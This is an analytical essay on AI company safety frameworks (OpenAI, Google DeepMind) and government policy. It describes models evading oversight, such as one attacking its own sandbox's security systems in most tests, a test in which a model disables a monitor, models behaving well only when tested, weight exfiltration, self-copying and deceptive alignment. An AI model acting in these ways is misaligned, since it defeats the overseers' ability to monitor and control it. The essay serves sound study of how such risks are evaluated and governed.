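| Cybersecurity | Finds valuable security holes in well-defended systems and shows how to exploit them without human help, or carries out such an attack when given a detailed strategy | Develops working attacks on unknown holes of every severity in all software projects; or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal |
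| Persuasion | Is as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent" | Can convince almost anyone to act against their own interest |

The CBRN ratings largely depend on how many people could make a weapon with the model's help. A model rated Medium helps experts, who are few. One rated High also helps people with basic training, and one rated Critical helps anyone. For autonomy, a model rated Medium can do things like rent a server or complete a small freelance job.

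Under the framework, evaluators would use the same tests to rate a model before and after safeguards. For the rating before safeguards, they would also test copies of the model fine-tuned for a particular kind of misuse. They would run the tests at every doubling of effective compute and after a major breakthrough in methods.

One of OpenAI's sample tests would compare people writing pathogen instructions with and without the model's help. OpenAI planned to run this test with both undergraduates and people with doctorates, and to score the answers for accuracy, completeness and originality. In a persuasion test, the model would try to talk OpenAI employees into running code with a hidden flaw or copying the model's weights to a new location.

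The examples contained no real results, and OpenAI left most of the scores as "X%". Outsiders therefore couldn't tell how much better the group with the model would have to score before OpenAI rated the model High.

### What each rating allowed

OpenAI could release a model only if its rating after safeguards was Medium or lower, and could develop it further only if that rating was High or lower. The rating before safeguards determined how well the company had to protect the model from theft.

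| Before safeguards | After safeguards | Release | Further development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | Medium or Low | Allowed | Allowed |
| High | Medium or Low | Allowed with hardened security | Allowed with hardened security |
| High | High | Forbidden | Allowed with hardened security |
| Critical | High | Forbidden | Allowed with hardened security and good evidence that the model will not start Critical-level tasks unless told to |
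| Critical | Critical | Forbidden | Only work that makes the model safer |

A model could therefore be extremely dangerous without safeguards and still be released, as long as the safeguards were good enough. OpenAI also promised that if it expected a model to reach Critical, it would have safeguards ready by the time the model did.

OpenAI suggested that it might lower a model's rating by offering the model only to trusted customers. But it planned to produce both ratings by running the same tests with and without safeguards, and restricting who can use a model does not change its test scores. Someone would have to judge how much a limited release should lower the rating, and OpenAI did not explain how.

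### Who made the decisions

The Preparedness team ran the tests and reported every month. A Safety Advisory Group, made up of people from across the company, assessed the evidence and recommended what to do. The chief executive, or someone he chose, made the decision, and the board could reverse it.

The advisers had little independence. OpenAI's leadership appointed them after consulting the board, and could make decisions without them. The Preparedness Framework states that they could not "filibuster". They were also supposed to recommend the least disruptive measures that did not compromise safety, with a pause as the last resort.

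The same procedure applied to changes in the framework. OpenAI's leadership could make a change, which stood unless the board objected, whereas Anthropic's board had to approve changes to its own framework before they took effect.

The team could also ask for an urgent decision if a severe risk appeared suddenly, and the company would practise for emergencies at least once a year. Independent auditors would check the ratings, but the advisory group, the leadership or the board would decide how often.

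### Mowshowitz's objections

Zvi Mowshowitz went through the text almost line by line in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*. The framework exceeded his expectations. He liked the frequent tests and the separate thresholds for release and training, and he was glad that the board now had an option other than firing the chief executive. He still thought the Critical thresholds were too high. For instance, if a test shows that a model can escape past the company's existing security, the model may already have escaped. He wanted OpenAI to stop when more training might produce a Critical model, rather than wait until it had one.

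OpenAI's promise to act on forecasts partly addresses this, but only if the forecasts are accurate. Even an accurate forecast would not necessarily stop the training, because OpenAI could continue if it expected safeguards to bring the rating down to High. Mowshowitz objected strongly, because the company would then be training a model that could, say, hack any computer on Earth, and nobody knew whether the training itself was safe. The rule did not distinguish between safeguards that help during training, such as keeping the model on isolated machines, and those that don't, such as refusing customers' requests.

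He also thought High and Critical were too close together. A determined person with a digital textbook and a chatbot can learn the relevant parts of introductory biology in a few months, so there may be little practical difference between helping someone who has taken the course and helping anyone. If the two levels nearly coincide, a High rating gives the company little warning that a model is approaching Critical.

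Mowshowitz found the persuasion ratings especially vague, and a biologist he cited called the proposed biology tests nonsense. Mowshowitz thought this was too harsh, since OpenAI had not meant the examples as finished instructions. OpenAI described its thresholds as "speculative" and expected to revise them. More exact numbers would not necessarily have been better in 2023, since Anthropic later decided that its very exact threshold for autonomy was in the wrong place. But a company that leaves the numbers open can choose them after seeing how its model performs.

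A wider worry was that the framework would work only if OpenAI followed its intent as well as its wording. In OpenAI's sample ratings, safeguards lowered a model's political persuasiveness to that of a poor article. Mowshowitz pointed out that if the company achieved this by making the model refuse political requests, the model could still persuade people of other things. Staff could also adjust a model until it scored just below High, then release it when it was almost as dangerous as before. Independent audits could catch some of this if the auditors had enough access and could publish their findings.

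Mowshowitz also wanted the Preparedness team, the advisory group, the leadership and the board each to have a veto over risky steps. He compared OpenAI's arrangement to the launch of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which engineers could advise against but not prevent. A company may need to decide quickly in an emergency. That is a reason not to let a committee block every decision, but it isn't a good reason to deny the committee a veto over going ahead, because that veto would not slow down a decision to stop.

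### The first releases under the framework

OpenAI published findings from its tests alongside its major releases. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists reports for GPT-4o, o1, Operator, o3-mini, deep research and GPT-4.5.

In a February 2025 update for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) still described the ban on developing models rated above High as one of its rules. Two months later, it wrote that its models had so far been safe to release because of their limitations. Even without safeguards, it had found none capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. The rules for dangerous models had therefore not been seriously tested in those areas.

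OpenAI's models approached the High threshold for biology in June 2025, according to the company's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity.

### The end of the persuasion category

On 15 April 2025 OpenAI replaced the beta with version 2 and stopped tracking persuasion under the framework. It now tracked a danger only if it was plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI judged that persuasion did not meet these criteria and would deal with it through its rules for how models should behave, restrictions on using its tools in political campaigns, and investigations of misuse.

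This has some merit, because a persuasive model might distort an election over several months, which would give journalists, rivals and officials time to respond. Researchers also find persuasion difficult to measure, because people's reactions depend so much on the topic and who they are.

But this argument works much better for the High level than for the Critical one. A model that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interest might cause harm very quickly. OpenAI itself warned in 2023 that such a model could extract secrets and help control nation-states. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz found the company's argument unconvincing and quoted the old Critical threshold against it.

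In version 2, OpenAI kept parts of the old category within two research areas, which had weaker rules than the tracked dangers. It listed deception among the ways a model might undermine its safeguards, and mentioned tricking people as part of a model's ability to carry out long tasks alone. Autonomous replication also became a research area, while AI that improves itself became a separate tracked category.

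Version 2 also changed how OpenAI decided whether a model was safe enough. It kept only the High and Critical levels and dropped the rating of a model's risk after safeguards. Instead, the advisory group judged whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. This made more sense for measures such as limiting who can use a model, which don't affect its test scores, but it also removed a fairly clear limit. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post, praised the clearer structure and the attention to models that misbehave inside the company. But it argued that the text committed OpenAI to little, because OpenAI had not specified how sure it had to be that the safeguards worked.

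OpenAI could now also adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable protections. It promised to announce any such change publicly, and to make the change only if doing so did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

### GPT-6 Astra and the rules of 2023

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI warned that Astra might be Critical, a conclusion it had reached only the night before, after several days of tests. By 1 September it was convinced that Astra was Critical. According to OpenAI, Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and combined them into an attack that escaped the browser's protected area and let it run commands on the computer. It had also gained full control of a well-defended operating system from an ordinary user's account.

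Astra might not have counted as Critical in 2023. The beta required working attacks across "all software projects", which nobody could demonstrate. In version 2, OpenAI changed this to attacks across many well-defended critical systems, much as Mowshowitz had suggested. Astra might still have qualified under the other half of the definition, which stayed the same and covers new attack strategies developed from only a general goal. It would have been at least High, since it found and exploited vulnerabilities in well-defended systems by itself.

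For the release, the difference between High and Critical hardly matters, because the beta required a rating of Medium or lower after safeguards in both cases. It matters more for development:

| What the beta required of a Critical model | What OpenAI did with Astra |
|---|---|
| Safeguards ready by the time the model became Critical | Paused the work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements, after finding that it might be Critical |
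| A rating of High or lower after safeguards to continue development, and Medium or lower for release | Judged the safeguards sufficient under version 2, which had no such ratings |
| Good evidence that the model would not start Critical-level tasks unless told to | Tested whether it would attack nearby systems instead of doing its assigned task |
| Independent audits of the ratings | Planned tests with government agencies and AI safety organisations |

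OpenAI's public statements suggest that it did not get the warning time the beta was supposed to provide. In the beta's hypothetical cybersecurity scenario, OpenAI used six months' warning to stop training the model until the safeguards were ready. With Astra, OpenAI made the announcement after tests on a model that might already have crossed the threshold. OpenAI may have had private forecasts, but it did not mention any.

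Version 2 was stricter than the beta about development in one way. OpenAI had promised to halt work on a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. It paused only the activities that fell short of its new requirements. This could be consistent with the promise if it had already specified the standard, but OpenAI did not say when it did so in either of its two announcements about Astra.

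Astra's safeguards were substantial. In OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks aimed at cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in twelve still got past the model, which alone would make a Medium rating hard to defend, but OpenAI also had filters outside the model and stricter limits for suspicious accounts. Nobody tested all these layers together under the old scheme, so it is impossible to say whether Astra would have passed.

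The evidence about Astra's own behaviour was encouraging. OpenAI gave Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol very hard or impossible hacking tasks to see whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56 per cent of the tests, and Astra never did. But these were OpenAI's own simulations, and a model that behaves well in one setting may not do so in another. Astra also had monitors that could stop unauthorised actions, which would have been unnecessary if OpenAI had fully trusted the training.

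OpenAI released Astra on 3 September but limited access to the model's most advanced hacking abilities. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) called Astra the company's most capable broadly deployed model. OpenAI followed the beta's suggestion of trusted customers more closely with GPT-6 Cyber, a more specialised model built to find and exploit security flaws. It gave a small group of vetted customers access on 5 November, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

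The Preparedness team's status had become unclear by then. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the *Financial Times* had reported the team's break-up in July, but OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained. On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR and three other outside organisations would examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. These assessments may go further than the audits promised in 2023, but OpenAI announced them more than two months after Astra's release.

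### Newer documents

In May 2026 OpenAI introduced one further framework, the Frontier Governance Framework, to explain how its practices fit Californian and European rules (OpenAI, 2026). The Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of those practices. OpenAI included "harmful manipulation" among the risks in the new document, about a year after it had dropped the similar category of persuasion.

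By August, OpenAI was also rewriting the older framework as its models approached or crossed thresholds set mostly in 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits for the whole industry. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), developers would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before building more powerful systems, and the first threshold would concern whether they could reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage from its September pause as a reason for common rules.

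OpenAI suggested comparing models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other tests. Companies could apply this measure more easily than the beta framework's descriptions of what a biologist or hacker might achieve. But perplexity is an average over all the text a model is tested on, so developers would still need separate tests for weapons and cyberattacks.

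## Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024

Google DeepMind published its safety framework on 17 May 2024, the week before the AI Seoul Summit. It was the last of the three companies to publish one, and its framework was the most tentative. But the company's researchers had been working on the necessary tests for at least a year, and had already tried some of them on its Gemini models.

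### Whether a model can cause harm, and whether it would

In May 2023, almost four months before Anthropic published its policy, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar et al., 2023) described the tests developers would need and how they should use the results. It covered harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, or comparable damage to the political order, such as a war between states.

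They wanted dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could cause such harm, and alignment evaluations, which test whether it has a propensity to do so even if nobody wants it to. A model that can write a working computer virus has the capability, but it may never release one unless someone tells it to. Evan Hubinger relied on much the same distinction when he defended responsible scaling policies that autumn.

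Shevlane and colleagues expected propensity to be the harder of the two to test. A chatbot's statement that it doesn't object to being shut down is poor evidence of what it would do if it had a real chance to prevent a shutdown. A model that can tell when it is being tested might also behave well only during the test. They therefore suggested, as a cautious rule of thumb, that developers treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misused it or that its own aims were bad.

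They listed nine abilities to look for:

- attacking computer systems
- deceiving people
- persuading and manipulating people
- planning and carrying out political strategies
- getting or building weapons
- making long plans and adapting them to obstacles
- building other AI systems
- situational awareness, such as knowing whether it is in training, in a test or in use
- self-proliferation, meaning that it can escape, earn money and run more copies of itself

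A model does not need all of these abilities to be dangerous. Shevlane (2023) explained in *An early warning system for novel AI risks* that the user, a hired worker or another AI system can supply a missing one. The TaskRabbit worker in the GPT-4 test is a small example.

The paper had 21 authors, ten of them at Google DeepMind. The others included Jack Clark of Anthropic, Yoshua Bengio, Paul Christiano and two people from OpenAI. Kahn (2023), in *Top A.I. companies are getting serious about A.I. safety*, found this collaboration more interesting than the details of the proposal, because competition was making the companies secretive about their models. The collaboration may also help explain why the companies' later frameworks were so similar, since people from all three had already agreed in print that worrying test results could justify stopping a training run.

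### What the results should decide

Shevlane and colleagues wanted test results to influence decisions throughout a model's life. Before a large training run, a developer would test earlier and smaller models and try to predict how the new one would perform. It would test the new model at regular intervals during training. If the results were worrying enough, it would delay or pause the run, find out what had gone wrong, and change its training methods or settle for a weaker model.

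They also recommended two measures that make a pause less expensive. Developers should have other work ready for the computers it would leave idle, and should not firmly promise customers or investors a particular model by a particular date.

The developer would release a model gradually as evidence of its safety accumulated, and keep testing it afterwards, because users might find new ways to use it. It would share its risk assessments with outsiders and report worrying results to other developers and regulators. In a mature system, a regulator or an outside auditor might have to approve a risky training run.

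Reporting test results could also do harm, since a rival that learned of a model's impressive performance might rush its own release. Shevlane and colleagues suggested that developers promptly tell one another about important alignment problems, but report dangerous abilities only if they passed a fairly high threshold.

They also warned that developers might train models to pass the tests, much as Volkswagen built cars that did well in emissions tests and badly on the road. Keeping some tests private would help. But a developer that never trained on the tests could still have a milder version of the problem. If it keeps only the training methods whose models pass, it may eventually favour methods that produce models good at looking safe.

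### Testing the Gemini models

Google applied some of these ideas to its first Gemini models. *Gemini* (2023), the company's report on them, describes tests in five areas, with mostly reassuring results.

| Area | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Practice hacking puzzles, with access to a command line | Solved various entry-level puzzles but struggled with longer exploration and planning |
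| Persuasion and deception | One-to-one conversations with human participants | Succeeded in some cases; mixed results overall |
| Self-proliferation | Difficult tasks related to getting resources and self-improvement | Not close to succeeding at most of them |
| Situational awareness | Opportunities to change the systems the model was running on | Generally did not notice them without hints |
| CBRN | 50 hostile questions each on biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, and over 360 questions on chemicals | Unlikely to give information that would lead to a catastrophe |

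In March 2024 Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a fuller account, *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*. It covered the same five areas, with "self-reasoning" in place of situational awareness, according to *ANCHOR* (2026), a paper on testing AI agents.

Phuong described some of the tests in a talk, *Dangerous Capability Evals*. In one self-reasoning test, the model had to write an angry email containing a swear word, but a monitor blocked any swear word it produced. To succeed, the model had to detect the monitor and switch it off. The self-proliferation tasks included building a product that people would pay for and editing a podcast so that a celebrity seemed to ask for donations on the model's behalf.

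She also gave rough figures for progress. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which followed Gemini 1.0 Ultra within about three months, did about 20 per cent better on most tests and about 10 per cent better on some of the persuasion tests. The team then spent a few weeks on elicitation, which means getting better performance out of existing models, and gained roughly another 30 per cent, so the earlier scores had evidently been well below what the models could do. If these figures are comparable, elicitation improved the scores more than the new model did.

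The team tried to measure how much help a model needed to finish a task, because a pass or fail result does not show how close the model is to succeeding. It measured this help in bits, where one bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. A person who picks the best of eight equally likely actions for the model gives it three bits of help, because 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. If one version of a model needs 30 bits and the next needs 15, the model has improved even though both versions fail unaided. The team hoped to plot these numbers over time and estimate when the model would need no help.

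In late 2023 it also asked superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, when frontier models would reach certain dangerous levels. According to Phuong, they expected models to reach some of these levels by 2025 or 2027. She said the existing tests were still too easy to show that a model justified drastic action, and that their connection to real dangers was "very rough".

### Seven thresholds

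The framework is built around Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), Google DeepMind's term for capability thresholds. Google DeepMind (2024) chose seven initial CCLs in four areas. Each describes the minimum capabilities a model would need to cause severe harm in a particular way.

| Area | Critical Capability Level | What the model can do |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Autonomy level 1 | Get resources by itself and use them to run more copies of itself on rented computers |
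| Biosecurity | Bio amateur enablement level 1 | Significantly help a non-expert develop a known biological threat |
| Biosecurity | Bio expert enablement level 1 | Significantly help someone with a doctorate or more develop a new and severe one |
| Cybersecurity | Cyber autonomy level 1 | Fully automate opportunistic attacks on poorly protected organisations |
| Cybersecurity | Cyber enablement level 1 | Enable an amateur to carry out sophisticated, severe attacks |
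| Machine-learning research | Machine Learning R&D level 1 | Significantly speed up AI research, for instance by tripling the pace of improvement in algorithms |
| Machine-learning research | Machine Learning R&D level 2 | Fully automate AI research at a fraction of what human researchers cost |

To see how the method works, suppose an amateur wants to shut down a power grid.

1. The analysts trace the path to the harm. The attacker has to get into the operator's network, avoid being noticed, reach the machines that control the grid and disable them.
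2. They ask what stops him now. Such attacks take a great deal of expertise and effort at many stages, and an amateur has little expertise.
3. They ask what the model would have to add. It would have to get him through the stages he can't manage, but it wouldn't have to carry out the whole attack.
4. That minimum becomes the threshold. Here it is cyber enablement level 1, for which the framework's own example is an attack that disrupts critical national infrastructure.

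This keeps each threshold connected to a harm that people can understand and argue about. It also shows that a model can be dangerous well before it can act alone. But the threshold describes what an attacker could achieve, which evaluators can hardly test directly. They have to use substitutes, such as hacking puzzles, and decide which score corresponds to a real attack on a power grid. Google DeepMind gave no such scores.

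The minimum can also change while the model stays the same. If someone publishes a tool that handles the first stage of the attack, an amateur needs less help from the model, so a threshold that was right when the company wrote it could become too high.

### The test interval

Google DeepMind aimed to test its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. It would design "early warning evaluations" to detect when a model might reach a Critical Capability Level (CCL) before the next round of tests.

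Zvi Mowshowitz thought the interval between tests was too long. In *On DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework*, he pointed out that a model only 2.5 times as large takes roughly six times the effective compute. Developers usually increase the amount of training text along with model size, and compute grows with both (2.5 × 2.5 = 6.25). He cited outside estimates that OpenAI, which planned to test at every doubling, might need as many as eight rounds of tests between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Google DeepMind would have needed only three rounds for the same 256-fold increase.

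Testing less often is safe if models' abilities grow smoothly enough for evaluators to extrapolate from one test to the next. Google DeepMind had some reason to expect this, and was investing more than most in measuring partial progress. Mowshowitz doubted that anyone could rely on smooth growth. He welcomed the additional tests every three months, but saw no reason to expect tests on a fixed schedule to catch sudden gains. The 30 per cent gain that Phuong's team achieved in a few weeks supports him on this point.

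### What an alarm would set off

When a model passed the early warning tests, Google DeepMind would write a response plan that took into account the test results and how it meant to use the model. If the right safeguards were not ready, it could put further development or release on hold, or "implement additional protocols", such as a more precise test. The company aimed to prevent any model from reaching a CCL without appropriate security, and not to release a model at a CCL without appropriate safeguards on its use.

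A more precise test is a sensible response to an early warning, since early warnings are meant to come too soon rather than too late. Anthropic could also write a better test after a false alarm, but only after pausing training and getting its board's approval. Google DeepMind did not say who would choose between the two options, or how often it could refine a test before it had to stop.

The framework had two sets of safeguard levels, both numbered from 0. The security levels roughly matched those in RAND's scale for protecting model weights.

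| Level | Security against theft | Rough RAND equivalent | Safeguards on use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Standard industry practice, such as multi-factor login | None given | Ordinary safety training and filters |
| 1 | Tighter control over who can reach the most valuable models | SL3 | Safeguards aimed at the particular dangerous ability, with periodic red-teaming |
| 2 | Hardly anyone outside the core research team can reach the weights alone | SL3 to SL4 | Release only after a red team shows that the safeguards meet a target set in a safety case |
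| 3 | People with such access must use tamper-resistant workstations | SL4 | High confidence that nobody can get at the ability at all |
| 4 | People generally cannot reach the weights, even in groups | SL5 | No such level |

The highest levels were still goals. SL5 was not yet achievable, and Google DeepMind called the highest level of safeguards on use "an open research problem". A model that needed either might have been delayed for a long time.

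Google DeepMind did not specify which level of safeguard each CCL required. Capability and safeguard levels are numbered independently, so a "level 1" ability in biology does not necessarily call for level 1 security. The company had listed preparing safeguards "in advance" as a core component of the general approach it was following. By that standard the framework was unfinished, because the company would write the plan for a dangerous model only after the model had triggered a warning.

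### Self-copying models as a misuse risk

Google DeepMind treated all four areas as problems of misuse. It described even a model that could earn money and copy itself onto rented computers as dangerous "if misused". For automated AI research, it worried that criminals or terrorists might use the model to build powerful AI systems of their own. It also thought that managing such a model badly could let AI advance uncontrollably fast, though this is not quite misuse in the ordinary sense.

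A year earlier, Shevlane and colleagues had proposed that developers consider both misuse and models with bad aims of their own. The framework left out the second risk and mentioned misaligned AI only as a possible addition, although Google DeepMind's test suite already included self-reasoning.

The omission matters because the two dangers need different safeguards. Filters and identity checks can stop a criminal from using a model to hack, but they do little if the company's own researchers give the model access to their computers and it acts against them. Mowshowitz accepted that Gemini 1.5 Pro was safe enough to keep inside the company, but he thought a much more capable model could be dangerous before anyone released or stole it, simply by communicating with its testers. He wanted the company to start checking for this as part of its autonomy tests.

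Google DeepMind had some excuse for waiting to address misalignment, since nobody had a reliable alignment evaluation in 2024, and Dragan and colleagues described the framework as a complement to the company's separate alignment research. But the company could have named the danger and said what it would do until such an evaluation existed, as Hubinger had suggested in 2023.

### "Weak and unambitious"

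Google DeepMind listed misalignment among many topics for future work. It also intended to improve its elicitation, forecast when models would reach CCLs, match safeguards to them, and perhaps add chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons to the framework. It was "exploring" whether to alert outside bodies when a model passed the early warning tests, and how to involve independent reviewers. It aimed to have the framework in place by early 2025, which it expected to be well before the risks became real. If the forecasters who expected models to reach some dangerous capability levels by 2025 were right, that schedule left little margin for delay or mistakes.

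Zach Stein-Perlman pointed out that the word "commit" did not appear in DeepMind's framework. Mowshowitz cited this, agreed with Stein-Perlman's overall assessment, and called the framework "weak and unambitious". He complained that it had levels of safeguards but no plans for using them.

Mowshowitz also thought most of the thresholds were far too high. Autonomy level 1 would have counted as Critical under OpenAI's framework. He regarded the complete automation of AI research as the singularity, the point after which AI improves itself too fast for people to follow. High thresholds would be less worrying if strict safeguards applied well below them, but without plans nobody could tell whether the safeguards would.

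Mowshowitz found it strange that the framework left out persuasion, since the company had tested Gemini 1.5 for it. A reader thought the chosen areas were much more likely than persuasion to lead to extreme harm, especially over the next few years. Mowshowitz saw one advantage over OpenAI's framework. Google DeepMind's rules applied to all of Google, whereas OpenAI's rules did not bind Microsoft, with which OpenAI shared its models.

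Albergotti (2024), in *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models*, was friendlier but noted that the company said little about the tests. He thought nobody yet knew whether the technology was good enough to make the framework work. Two weeks later, company executives came close to agreeing. Helen King, who had helped introduce the framework, said of models that handle sound and video as well as text, "We haven't matured the evaluation approach yet" (quoted by Albergotti (2024), in *Inside Google DeepMind’s effort to understand its own creations*).

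Some people thought even this was premature. Albergotti quoted Yann LeCun, Meta's chief scientist for AI, who argued that engineers had made jet engines extremely reliable before using them widely and would do the same with AI. LeCun thought it was too early to worry about human-level AI because nobody yet had even a hint of a design for it.

### The case for publishing early

Google DeepMind safety researchers Rohin Shah, Sebastian Farquhar and Anca Dragan answered the critics in the company's October 2024 summary of its safety work. They accepted that the framework contained no commitments, explaining that the science was at an early stage and best practices would have to evolve.

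One reader quoted this defence in the online discussion and found it alarming. The reader said that promising to write some unspecified plan after an alarm seemed like "a baseline of zero", and asked what the company would have to learn before it could make commitments, since without an answer the company could postpone them forever.

The immaturity of the science is a good reason not to fix a test score, as Anthropic's experience with its autonomy threshold suggests, but a much weaker reason not to connect the safeguards to the thresholds. Google DeepMind had already defined both, and could have published a provisional table of the security level needed for a model with each ability. It added that guidance in its next version, less than nine months later.

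Publishing an incomplete draft was still defensible. Dragan and colleagues hoped that sharing their approach would help companies, researchers and governments agree on standards. Even Mowshowitz thought any framework was far better than none, because outsiders can criticise a plan once they know what it is, as he and Stein-Perlman did in their reviews.

The draft may have helped inside the company as well. Shah and Farquhar (2026) wrote in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that the framework had played a key role in getting Google to start developing safeguards well before it needed them. Their example was probes, which check a model's internal activity for signs of misuse. Installing probes meant changing many parts of the systems that run Gemini, so it was useful to start early. They were assessing their own team's work, and their assessment also covered later, stronger versions of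 the framework. But a document without commitments can still give staff a reason to ask other departments for time and money.

### The gaps filled since

Later versions filled most of the gaps that critics had found. Version 2.0, of 4 February 2025, made much clearer which safeguards the company expected at each level of danger. It also covered deceptive alignment, in which a model deliberately hides bad aims. Shah and Farquhar say that no other company had yet included a section on misalignment. By July 2025, according to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google DeepMind was testing for deceptive alignment, and an outside group had examined whether the models would scheme or commit sabotage. Version 3.0, of September 2025, which Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) describe in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, added a threshold for harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI had stopped tracking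 persuasion. The company already required safety case reviews before releasing a model at a relevant CCL, and version 3.0 extended them to large internal uses of models that could greatly speed up AI research. Version 3.1, of 17 April 2026, added lower "tracked" levels so that the company could notice less extreme risks sooner. By then, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, each CCL had its own safeguard approach and security level, though the security levels were only recommendations.

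## How governments took up the format, October 2023 to the end of 2024

On 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit, President Joe Biden signed an executive order that made AI developers report on their most powerful models. Over the next fourteen months, governments began asking for something much closer to a safety framework. Sixteen companies each promised to publish a framework, and California's legislature passed a bill that would have made frameworks compulsory, but the governor vetoed it.

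### The American executive order

Biden's order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), used the Defense Production Act, which gives the president certain powers over industry for national defence. The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from developers of "dual-use foundation models". Developers had to report which of these models they were training or planning to train, who held the weights, how the weights were protected, and how the models had performed in red-team tests.

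The order defined these models largely by what they could do. A large, general model qualified if it performed very well at tasks that posed a serious risk to security, or could easily be modified to do so. The examples were making it much easier for non-experts to produce CBRN weapons, finding and exploiting security holes automatically, and evading human control by deception. Adding safeguards did not exempt a model. Anthropic had treated refusals in much the same way a month earlier.

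But nobody can apply such a definition until someone has tested the model, and the government wanted to hear about training runs in advance. So until the Commerce Department worked out better criteria, the duty to report depended on the amount of computation used in training. The threshold was 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, presumably because a specialised model can be dangerous at a much smaller size. Owners of computing clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second also had to report them. At full speed, such a cluster would take about twelve days (10^6 seconds) to perform 10^26 operations.

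The order included a safety framework's testing and security measures, but not the decision that should follow from the test results. The red-team reports had to cover biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and self-replication, much the same dangers as in the companies' July promises at the White House. A company whose model gave real help with a pathogen had to report that result, but the reporting rule did not stop the company from releasing the model. The order's main achievement was turning a promise to share information into a legal duty. It also told the Energy Department to build its own tests for nuclear, biological and chemical dangers, which would have made the government less dependent on the companies' results.

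The duty ended when President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*).

### The G7 code of conduct

On the day Biden signed his order, the G7 group of large democracies published the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*. The code is voluntary and lists eleven actions, from risk assessment to labelling AI-generated material. In *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct*, Inflection AI praised the code for extending the White House commitments beyond the United States.

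Developers following the code would test their systems at several points, especially before release, and publish red-teaming results on whether a model was fit to leave development. They would check whether a model could help with CBRN weapons, hack, copy itself, or train other models. Altman had described self-copying models to the Senate in May, and by October seven governments had officially listed them as a risk.

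The code also asks developers to publish their risk management policies, but a company could do that without publishing a safety framework. A policy on privacy and internal governance that never mentioned dangerous capabilities would satisfy the request. The G7 wrote that organisations should not develop or deploy systems in ways that "pose substantial risks to safety, security and human rights", but it neither defined "substantial" nor asked companies to define it in advance. Each company could therefore decide what the word meant after seeing its test results.

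### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, was the first of these instruments to impose lasting legal duties on developers of frontier models. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must evaluate the model (including by attacking it as an adversary would), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft.

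These duties cover most of what a safety framework covers, but in very general terms. The Act sets no capability thresholds and does not require training to pause when a safeguard is missing. It left the details to a code of practice, which experts were still drafting at the end of 2024. The duties did not apply until August 2025. Until then, companies knew they would be responsible for systemic risks in Europe, but not what they would have to do to comply.

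### The Seoul commitments

Governments first asked a large group of companies for safety frameworks at the AI Seoul Summit. On 21 May 2024, Britain and South Korea announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The group was much more varied than the seven companies that had made commitments at the White House, and included Mistral AI from France, Zhipu from China, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates.

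In the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived by AGORA, a public collection of AI policy documents, the companies promise to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". They also promise to check how close their models are to these thresholds, to explain how they chose the thresholds, and to continue developing or deploying a model only if they judge that the remaining risk would stay below them. If no safeguard can achieve that, they commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

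This is the basic procedure of a safety framework, and it fixed the main defect of the July 2023 promises. It also went further than some companies had gone on their own. Google DeepMind's framework, published four days before the Seoul summit, contained no firm commitments, but at the summit Google promised not to build a model whose risks it could not keep within limits.

The weakness is that each company chose its own limits. The commitments name no particular dangers and allow thresholds based on capabilities, estimated risk, safeguards or the setting in which people use the model. That was flexible enough to fit all three existing frameworks. A company had to take advice on its thresholds from "trusted actors", including its own government "as appropriate", but nobody had to approve the thresholds. The companies could also change their approach later if they explained the change in public.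 In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause and publicly explained why, but it is hard to see how a company can keep the promise about unmanageable risks while reserving the right to continue because its rivals do.

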